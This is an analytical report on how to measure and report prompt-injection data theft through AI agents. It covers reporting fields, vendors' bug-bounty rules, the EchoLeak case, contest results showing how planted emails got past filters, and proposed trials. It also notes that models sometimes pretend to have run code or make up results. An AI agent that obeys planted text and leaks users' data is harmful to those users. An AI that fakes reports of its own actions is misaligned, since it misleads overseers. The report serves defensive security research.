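The vendor would need 14 tries to bring this chance below 5%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, GitHub first dismissed a report about its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but later paid the finder $500. GitHub's statement would be much more informative if it included the number of tries.

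Vendors also change their products without telling anyone. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of hosted software often can't see which version they have, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the vendor fixes it. For example, nobody outside Microsoft can run Copilot as it was in January 2025. *SoK* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, treats results on hosted models as measurements made on a particular date, not permanent properties of the model. Outsiders probably can't recover details that a tester didn't record before the fix.

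Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a conversation number that the vendor can look up, has become more valuable. Good writing used to be some evidence of careful work, but anyone can now produce a convincing report with a language model. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the people who check reports used to spend their effort spotting obviously bad ones, and now have to work out whether a well-structured one describes a real flaw.

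### Ten fields

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and date | Product, model, means of access (website, app or programming interface), and the time of each run | The vendor may change the product the next day |
| Settings and safeguards | Connected tools, permissions, filters, confirmation prompts, and whether reasoning was on | Users may have protections that the tester switched off |
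| Attacker's knowledge and control | What he could write and where, and what he knew about the user's request and tools | An attack that relies on inside knowledge is harder to use on a stranger |
| User's actions | Every question, click and approval | People use "zero-click" in different senses |
| Attempts and successes | All runs, including failures | One success could come from two tries or from a thousand |
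| Data taken and proof of receipt | What left, and a log from the server that received it | An agent may try to send a file that never arrives |
| Dummy data | Whether the tester invented the data, and how realistic it was | Real data can expose people, while obvious fakes may change how a model behaves |
| Cost, time and skill | Hours, money, people and expertise | An attack can be hard to find but easy to copy |
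| Vendor's response | What the vendor confirmed, disputed and changed, with dates | The vendor can see what happened on its own servers |
| Reproduction | Who repeated the test, on which version, in how many tries | Someone who only retells the finder's account has tested nothing |

The version field should include more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, because one model can appear in many products. Most reporting forms collect only the name or leave the other details to an open text box.

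A report should state how many versions of an attack the testers tried, and how often the final version worked in new runs after they stopped changing it. Suppose a researcher writes 100 different emails, each with a 5% chance of working, and sends each one once. About five will succeed. If he publishes one of those five with a video, readers may think it is reliable, although it would fail 19 times out of 20. The number of versions helps show how hard the attack was to find, while the success rate in new runs estimates the risk to the next person who receives the email.

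A report is also easier to check if it counts how many runs reached each stage of the attack. In a hypothetical test, a tester sends one email to a test account and then asks the assistant 50 ordinary questions. The assistant retrieves the email 30 times and follows its instructions 15 times, and the tester receives the data 12 times. The attack therefore worked on 24% of the questions, but on 40% of the occasions when the assistant retrieved the email. With these counts, readers whose assistants search mail differently can see that the 24% might not apply to them, because it depends on how often the assistant retrieves the email.

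Some tests also need a control, a run without the planted text. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* ran each case with and without the planted text, and put the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed changes to the planted text that had other causes. A control matters more if the agent posts a password on a public page, since agents sometimes do that without being attacked. It is less important when the data arrives at an address that appears only in the planted text, because an agent would hardly pick that address by accident.

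A good way to prove a theft is to put a long random string in the test account and then find the same string in the receiving server's log. A model can't guess such a string, though it can make up a plausible password or pretend to have done something. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes reports in which the model only pretended to run code. A tester who puts different strings in the mail, the calendar and the stored files can also show which of them the attack reached. That would settle many of researchers' larger claims about data they could have taken but didn't.

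Using dummy data also helps researchers avoid breaking the rules for security testing. Anthropic forbids people who test its products from keeping any data they access, or from going further than they need to prove the flaw. But the dummy data has to look real, because a model may refuse to send what looks like a bank password and yet send a file called "test". The report should therefore describe the dummy data.

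### What reporting forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a platform for such reports, had seven fields, four of them compulsory, while MITRE's form for its ATLAS catalogue had 53, of which 15 were compulsory. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a field for whether the finder had made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who handle reports said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first.

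The researchers then built their own form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The steps for reproducing the flaw and statistical evidence are optional. The form accepts every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. This approach comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by several of the same researchers.

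Keeping the compulsory part short makes sense for a form meant to alert vendors. An office worker who notices that her AI assistant has sent a file to a stranger should be able to report it without running 50 trials. The vendor can check its logs and ask her questions. Readers of a published report usually can't do either, so a report that is good enough for a vendor may not support a public claim about how easy an attack is.

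### The exploit-maturity field

Version 4 of CVSS, the severity standard described earlier, has an Exploit Maturity field that records what attackers are known to be doing. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which maintains the standard, the score defaults to the worst case if the field is left blank. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* lists the three ratings, and the last column of the table compares them with the six evidence levels used here.

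| Rating | Condition | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported | No known public proof-of-concept code, reported attack, or public tool that makes attacks easier | 0 to 3 |
| Proof-of-Concept | Public proof-of-concept code, but no reported attack or public tool | Usually 1 to 3 |
| Attacked | A reported attack, successful or not, or a public or private tool that makes attacks easier | 4 or 5, but possibly lower if there is only a tool |

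The rating depends on what people have published or reported, so a real flaw can have a low rating. From January to early June 2025, EchoLeak would have been rated "Unreported", even though Aim had a working attack and had told Microsoft about it. A private attack kit is enough for an "Attacked" rating, even if there is no victim.

Earlier versions of CVSS rated exploit code partly on how reliably it worked. Code that worked in most situations where the flaw existed was rated "Functional", and one of the conditions for "High" was code that worked in every situation. Version 4 has neither. It also drops a field called Report Confidence. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a post about the draft by the security company Finite State, says this field almost always had the same value. That may be a good reason to drop it for ordinary software. For AI agents, though, whether an attack works reliably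 and who has confirmed it are two of the main points of disagreement, and the standard no longer has a field for either.

### What vendors pay for

Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. The programmes' rules influence what researchers write down, because a report the company can't use earns little or nothing.

OpenAI has the most specific rule on reproduction. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty that covers planted text which hijacks a user's agent or makes it leak sensitive information. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". If OpenAI applies the rule strictly, the public can infer from a reward, but not from a CVE number, that the attack works at least half the time.

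The announcement doesn't specify the number of tries, and with few tries the result depends a lot on luck. If the staff ran each attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. Attacks well below the threshold can also be dangerous if the attacker sends them to many people. A 50% rule reasonably limits the work of checking reports, but it gives researchers less reason to report an attack that works 20% of the time.

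Anthropic's rules of May 2026 set no rate. The company asks for steps detailed enough to reproduce the flaw and a working proof of concept, and may close theoretical reports written by AI. Microsoft requires the flaw to work on the latest version of Copilot and asks for the conversation's ID number, which should let staff look at the original exchange even if the attack fails when they try it. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full reward, for example $1,200 instead of $12,000 for a critical flaw that discloses information.

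Microsoft's older guidelines, which covered reports sent before 20 October 2026, also gave higher ratings to reports with a reliable proof of concept. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defines such a proof of concept as one that works reliably "within a reasonable period of time". That definition is probably clear enough for a flaw in Windows, but people could reasonably disagree about whether an attack that works on one run in five meets it.

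### Known issues

Vendors usually don't pay for flaws they already know about. Google (2023) excluded them from the reward criteria for its AI products. Microsoft typically pays nothing for known flaws in Copilot, or for categories of flaw for which it is working on a broad fix. Anthropic rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and warned in May that reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt would probably count as duplicates while it worked on a more general fix.

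These rules are fair to the vendors, since one underlying weakness can generate hundreds of reports. But they make the number of rewards a poor guide to the number of working attacks. They also allow a flaw to remain unfixed for a long time without anyone being paid to show that it still works. When Google released its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, Rehberger checked it for flaws he had reported in May to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. They were still there, he writes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, and Google began listing them publicly only after researchers started sending reports.

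A report that calls a flaw a "known issue" should therefore give the date the vendor first learned of it and the date somebody last confirmed that it still worked. A vendor's position can also change. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes another of Rehberger's findings, in which Claude sent a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic first classed this as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability, but later acknowledged that such reports were in scope, so someone who recorded only the first reply would have listed the flaw as rejected.

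### How much to publish

The researcher Aonan Guan used planted text to steal keys and other credentials through agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid him bounties, GitHub after replying that it "could not reproduce" the problem, but The Next Web reports that none of them published a security notice or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation. Anyone who kept using an old version of one of these tools might never have learned of the danger.

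This is a good argument for publishing more. Besides helping users, it would let other developers test their own products against the same attack. Public reports also put pressure on vendors. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up the release of fixes for ordinary software.

Publishing the attack itself, however, helps people who couldn't have invented it. According to the CVSS specification, as reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, public code or instructions that are easy to use add unskilled people to the pool of attackers. With agents, one vendor's fix may not remove the danger, because the same text can work on other companies' models, as it often did in the Arena's tests.

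Most of what a reader needs to judge a report is harmless. Attackers can't steal email just by knowing that an attack worked 12 times in 50, that the user had to ask a question, or that the test took place on 3 March. Only the exact text of the attack and the way it gets past filters would help them much, and readers can do without these if someone independent has seen them and repeated the test. So companies that withhold everything about a flaw for safety reasons are withholding far more than they need to, at least once they have fixed it.

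### Staged access

The Arena's organisers shared different amounts of their data with different groups. They published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, along with the test environment, so anyone can run their own attacks in it. Each developer that took part received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK and US government institutes received everything. Dziemian and colleagues also offer to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks on request, so a developer can get a score without seeing the attacks.

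The 95 public attacks are of limited use for checking the results. All of them had worked on Qwen, one of the weakest models, but none had worked on a closed model. This makes them fairly safe to publish, but a company that tested a closed model with them should expect a success rate close to zero, whatever the model's real weaknesses. Others can use the attacks to check that the test environment works, but they would need the full record of attempts to check the published success rates.

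The two institutes have that record, but they are not entirely independent reviewers because members of both helped write the paper, along with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the companies' competing interests make it harder to favour any one of them. Still, a recount by a group with no part in the contest would be better evidence.

Researchers could use a similar arrangement for flaws in live products. They would give the full attack to the vendor and to an independent tester, such as CERT/CC or a government institute. The tester would repeat the attack before the vendor fixed the flaw, and publish only the date, the number of tries and the number of successes. The details could follow once users were safe.

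Current rules can make it harder for others to check a report. Anthropic supports publication in principle, but asks researchers not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. Participants in its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy before a fix protects users, since anyone who knows about an attack could leak it. But the period before the fix is also the only time an outsider can repeat the test on the real product. Vendors could resolve this by approving a few independent testers in advance, or by keeping a copy of the old version for them to use.

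### EchoLeak as a filled-in form

EchoLeak has one of the fullest public records of any attack of this kind. The table fills in the ten fields using the accounts by Aim, Microsoft, the press and academic researchers discussed earlier. The last column lists what these accounts omit, although Aim or Microsoft may know it.

| Field | Public record | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and date | Microsoft 365 Copilot; working attack in January 2025, repair finished in May | Version of Copilot and of its model; dates of the runs |
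| Settings and safeguards | Three of Microsoft's protections, all of which failed | Whether the test account had the usual settings |
| Attacker's knowledge and control | One email from outside the organisation | How closely the email had to match the employee's question |
| User's actions | A question to Copilot, by Aim's account | Nothing, but the accounts disagree |
| Attempts and successes | At least one success | Number of attempts; success rate |
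| Data taken and proof of receipt | Text from Copilot's context; Microsoft confirmed that the flaw could disclose information | The item taken |
| Dummy data | Aim's own test, with no known outside victim | Whether Aim had invented the data |
| Cost, time and skill | About three months of work by a specialist team | Number of people, hours and money |
| Vendor's response | CVE number, repairs in April and May, statement that no customers were affected | Which records Microsoft searched |
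| Reproduction | Confirmation by Microsoft | Any test by an independent outsider |

The disagreement about the user's actions shows why this field should list exact steps. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack worked "without user interaction", which may mean only that the employee did nothing unusual. An entry such as "email sent at 9:00, question typed at 10:00, no other action" would have made clear what the employee did.

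The missing success rate matters most for the dispute over how easy data theft is, because the three months of work show only that finding the attack was hard, not how often it worked once found.

Publishing the missing figures would not be dangerous, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many times Aim tested an email that stopped working in May 2025. The figures can come only from records that Aim and Microsoft kept at the time, because nobody can repeat the test on the live product any more.

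## What tests and records would settle whether it is easy or hard?

The most useful test would measure how much time and money, and how many attempts, people of different skill levels need to steal dummy data from a named product in its default settings. That would show how hard the theft is, but measuring how often criminals do it requires records of real attacks. The main public records in December 2026 are catalogues of exploited flaws, incident databases and some insurance figures, and none of them is good enough yet for that purpose.

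### Measuring ease

"Easy" can be defined as a low median cost, time and number of attempts for attackers of a stated skill level to first succeed. The median is the point by which half of them have succeeded.

Evaluators of secure hardware already score attacks in a similar way, giving more points to harder attacks. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compares two such schemes. The general one gives up to 19 points for time (the maximum is for attacks that take more than six months), 8 for expertise, 11 for inside knowledge of the target and 10 for limited access to it. The smartcard scheme scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. Scores for attacks on agents need the same distinction, because EchoLeak took specialists three months to find, but anyone could have sent the finished email in a minute.

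Testers could also measure the difficulty of data theft by the working time it takes. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this kind of measure to compare two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the second model's safeguards against biological misuse. The attackers in that comparison were users seeking forbidden help, not strangers stealing data.

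The median is a better measure than the average because a few very slow attackers can distort an average. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, where one of the filters was a second language model that judged each email, the teams that beat that filter needed an average of 506 ± 948 attempts. A spread that large means some teams needed thousands of attempts and many needed far fewer than 506.

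That average also leaves out every team that gave up. On the level that required stealing information, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, only 32% of the teams that tried got past this filter. Because fewer than half succeeded, the median for all the teams that tried is "not reached", and a trial should report it that way. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer this share of teams to the share of emails that succeeded, because teams wrote many drafts on one level and then reused the successful ones on other levels.

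*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) applies a related measure to attacks written by AI. It reports the share of scenarios in which an attacker that learns from its failures still hasn't succeeded after *k* attempts. The median number of attempts needed to succeed is the value of *k* at which this share falls to half. The researchers switched off the protections around Google's models, so their results don't describe a product in its default settings.

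The table shows how one product could be both easy and hard to attack. All the figures are invented.

| Attacker | Stole the dummy file within ten working days | Median time | Median attempts | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in attacks on agents | 8 of 10 | 3 days | 60 | $3,000 |
| Programmer new to such attacks | 3 of 10 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Office worker | 0 of 10 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
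| Office worker with an expert's finished attack | 9 of 10 | 1 hour | 4 | $150 |

An expert can easily steal data through this product, but other people would find it hard until an expert sells the finished attack. After that, anyone with $150 can do it easily, even though the product hasn't changed.

People could still disagree about what counts as "easy", but they would have a cost per stolen file to judge by. Suppose the expert sends his $3,000 attack to 1,000 mailboxes and gets a file from 2% of them. Each of the 20 files costs him $150, which is cheap for a company's merger plans but expensive for a holiday itinerary.

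### A trial on live products

The vendor would have to authorise the trial. Testers would then set up dummy accounts with ordinary-looking mail and files, and people would use the assistant for normal office work without knowing when an attack was coming. The attackers would know only what an outsider could find out, though they could practise on their own copy of the product. A few people at the vendor would know about the trial, but the staff who run the vendor's filters shouldn't know which accounts are part of it.

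The organisers and the vendor should agree beforehand on the budget, what counts as an attempt, and what counts as success. Success could mean, for example, that a random string from a dummy file reaches an outside server within ten working days. Without this agreement, the organisers might count it as a success when an agent merely opened the file, or the vendor might dismiss a theft because the user had asked an unusual question.

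The trial should record how far each attempt got, including the failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this for the first phase of LLMail-Inject:

| Stage | Emails that got this far |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Not detected by a filter | 180,000 |
| Made the assistant call its email tool | 7,200 |
| Sent to the right address | 6,100 |
| Sent with the right content | 3,000 |

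Fewer than 1% of the emails passed every stage. One trial should measure all the stages together, because in this contest the emails that worked best on the model were also the easiest to detect. The filters caught about half of all emails, but 34,000 of the roughly 41,000 that made the assistant call its email tool. Someone who measured the two rates separately and multiplied them would have expected about 20,000 undetected tool calls, nearly three times the real number.

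A small trial could settle a large disagreement. If the true median for experts were longer than ten days, each expert would have less than an even chance of succeeding in that time. Five out of five would then succeed less than about 3% of the time:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Five quick successes would therefore be strong evidence that the product is easy for experts of that kind, and five failures would be equally strong evidence that the median time is longer than ten days. If the results were mixed, the test would need more people. The experts would need proper pay, since few would work for two weeks for a $500 prize.

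A second team should then repeat the work. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, already requires something like this. Under its *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators rerun a sample of the developer's tests and devise others. If the results differ and nobody can explain why, the evaluators may need to enlarge the sample. They must also describe their tests in enough detail for another evaluator to get an "equivalent result".

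With agents, "equivalent" results have to allow for chance. If one team succeeds in 12 of 50 runs and another in 6 of 50, the difference could easily be luck. The same rates over 200 runs each, 48 successes against 24, would be hard to explain by luck.

The second team should repeat the trial after each major update. It should rerun the old attacks to see whether the vendor has blocked them, and also let attackers start afresh to see whether the product has become harder to attack. CAISI likewise argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target. It has already compared models on this kind of attack, and found that DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending out users' login credentials than leading US models were.

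### What each side should expect

The two views predict different results for a leading product with its safeguards on:

| Part of the trial | If theft is easy | If theft is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days' work by experts | Most succeed, many within days | Most fail |
| Ten days' work by programmers new to such attacks | A good share succeed | Almost all fail |
| A finished attack, sent to new accounts | Works on many of them | Rarely works, because users' requests and settings differ |
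| A fresh start after an update | Experts succeed again about as quickly | Experts need much longer, or fail |

Theft is probably hard if most of 20 well-paid experts fail against several leading products and a second team gets the same result. It is probably easy if most of the experts succeed within days, especially if beginners can then reuse the attacks.

If OpenAI is right that attacks will get harder but never impossible, the experts' median time should rise each year while some of them still succeed. This view is harder to refute, because almost any result fits it unless every expert fails. Its supporters could make it testable by stating how fast they expect the median time to rise.

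Some results would do little to show which side is right. Most people on either side would probably expect an office worker with no help to fail, and one expert in 20 succeeding on the ninth day could fit either view.

Willison's 2025 claim was strongest for agents that users assemble themselves, so the trial should include at least one. If attackers could steal data through that agent within hours but failed with the finished products, data theft would be easy through self-assembled agents but hard through finished ones.

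Each side could also explain away a result it disliked by saying that the attackers were too weak or the settings too permissive. Both sides should therefore approve the attackers, products and budget before the trial begins.

### Catalogues of exploited flaws

A trial can't show how often real thefts happen. For ordinary software, the best-known public record of real attacks is CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). It had 1,726 entries on 26 September 2026, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, which compares several such lists.

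The KEV catalogue does not appear to contain any flaw that its finders classed as prompt injection. MITRE's *CWE-1427* is the official class for such flaws. On 23 November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page listed 17 flaws in the class, none of them in KEV. The classification isn't reliable, though. One of the 17 is an ordinary file-loading flaw in a building-control tool, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* counts 19 flaws in the class. Vendors may also have filed prompt injection flaws under other classes, so KEV could still contain one.

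Finding none of the 17 in KEV is also what one would expect even if criminals used injection flaws as often as any others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the flaws that researchers found with AI, roughly the same as the rate for all flaws. At that rate, the chance that none of 17 would be on the list is:

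(1 − 0.013)¹⁷ ≈ 0.80

The 1.3% comes from the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own catalogue, so the comparison is rough. But with an 80% chance of finding nothing, the empty result is almost no evidence about whether injection flaws are safer than others.

KEV also misses many flaws. Miggo Security matched 572 exploits to flaws in open-source software and found that 88% of the flaws with exploits were not in KEV, according to BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*. That figure overstates the gap in KEV's record of real attacks, because an exploit may be published code that no criminal has used. A theft like Cline's might never appear in KEV, because the weakness was in how one company had set up its own agent, not in a product that other organisations could patch.

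KEV contains flaws in AI products, which can cause confusion. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the September additions included LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to language models. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* mentions another addition in March, in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Langflow ran code without checking who had asked for it, so an attacker could exploit it directly, without tricking a model.

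Expel, a security company, found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 flaws in AI products, or about 50 flaws. Expel's evidence includes proofs of concept and forecasts of future exploitation as well as real attacks, so the figure doesn't show how many of the flaws criminals have used. For one flaw that could leak data from Claude Code, the evidence Expel lists is a demonstration.

In another KEV entry, the attackers used AI, as in the September case from Spain. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that hackers used agents to find a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images.

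### Incident databases

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. One entry from June 2026 is titled *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection to Compromise Developer Machines*. The entry describes how researchers at 0DIN, a Mozilla security project, "demonstrated" that such an attack was possible. It mentions no victim, but anyone who read only the title would think programmers had been attacked.

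The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could cause harm, and it labelled this entry an incident. According to the AI-written explanation, the demonstration caused "direct harm" through "potential unauthorized access", but potential access is a reason to call something a hazard. The page has a note that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads the data and counts incidents may never see it.

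The AI Incident Database was more careful with the Cline theft. Its entry has a named human editor, uses cautious wording, and links to two responses from the company. It still lists Cline users among those allegedly harmed. That is defensible, because they got software they hadn't asked for, but the listing doesn't mean they lost data.

A count of incidents would treat the 0DIN demonstration and the Cline theft as equal. On the evidence scale, the theft is level 4, but the demonstration is at most level 3 because it had no outside victim. Databases could keep such cases distinct by recording in three separate fields whether anyone attacked an unwilling victim, whether data left the system, and who confirmed it. An AI could draft the entries, but a person should check those fields against the original source.

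### Insurance claims

Insurers have a financial reason to find out what caused a loss. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from the insurer Resilience lists no losses from prompt injection or the misuse of agents in the first half of 2026. Losses caused by people believing a fraudulent message, voice or request made up 85.3% of the total by value, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports the same findings, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

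This is better evidence than a lack of news stories, because companies that want their insurer to pay have to report their losses. It counts against the idea that injection was already a major cause of expensive losses at large firms. Resilience's clients have average revenues of about $2 billion a year, so its figures don't cover individuals like Anna or small companies.

The number of losses behind the figures may also be small. Resilience had 45.9 claims per 100 policies, but only 3.4% of the claims involved a loss, which is about 1.6 losses per 100 policies. It doesn't give the number of policies. If there were, say, 30 losses and none came from injection, the true share of losses caused by injection could still be almost 10%.

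Thefts that the victim never notices, or blames on something else, would not appear in these figures as injection. A small loss may also fall below the client's deductible. Resilience expects losses from attacks by autonomous AI to lag behind the demonstrations, and losses from injection could lag for the same reasons.

### Vendors' counts and reports to regulators

Vendors could provide the best evidence, because their servers handle the planted messages and the agents' replies. In system cards, vendors report results from tests, not from attacks on customers. A useful count of real attacks would include how many attempts the vendor blocked, how many succeeded and how many outside messages its agents read in the same period. It should also group copies of the same message, so that one criminal's mass mailing isn't mistaken for the work of many attackers.

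A count of blocked attempts says little by itself, because the most dangerous attacks are the ones the filter missed. Vendors could estimate how many they missed by running two filters that work differently. Suppose the first catches 80 planted messages and the second catches 50, of which 40 are the same. The first filter has then caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all planted messages, the total is:

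80 ÷ 0.8 = 100

The two filters together caught 90, so about ten got past both. This estimate assumes that a message that gets past one filter is no more likely than others to get past the second. A skilled attacker's message may well get past both, so ten would be a minimum. An outside auditor should check the logs, since a vendor benefits from a low number.

Reports to regulators would cover some of what vendors can't see, such as agents that companies build themselves. The Spanish case shows that regulators already receive reports of breaches involving AI agents. To be useful here, a report would have to state whether the agent belonged to the victim or the attacker, and whether it had read outside text before the data left. If reporting were compulsory, companies would keep fewer thefts quiet, but they still couldn't report thefts they never notice.

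Decoy files could reveal some thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed. A company can store a fake password in a file, where no employee would use it, and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If the alarm goes off, someone has read the file, and the agent's logs may show how. An attacker who reads documents without trying the fake password would still escape notice.

### What no test can settle

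Every measured rate applies only to the product version and attackers tested, as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code showed. Regular trials can show whether a product is getting harder to attack, but someone could still find a much better method.

An attacker's skill level may also stop mattering much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, AI agents wrote and revised the attacks, with up to 320 tries at each scenario. If criminals get tools like these, the median for office workers could fall close to the median for experts without any change to the product. Trials will therefore need a group of novices with the best AI help the public can buy.

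A single success proves that a theft is possible, even if 10,000 other attempts failed, but it doesn't show that the theft is easy. A low number of real thefts wouldn't prove that it is hard either, if criminals can make money more easily by deceiving people.
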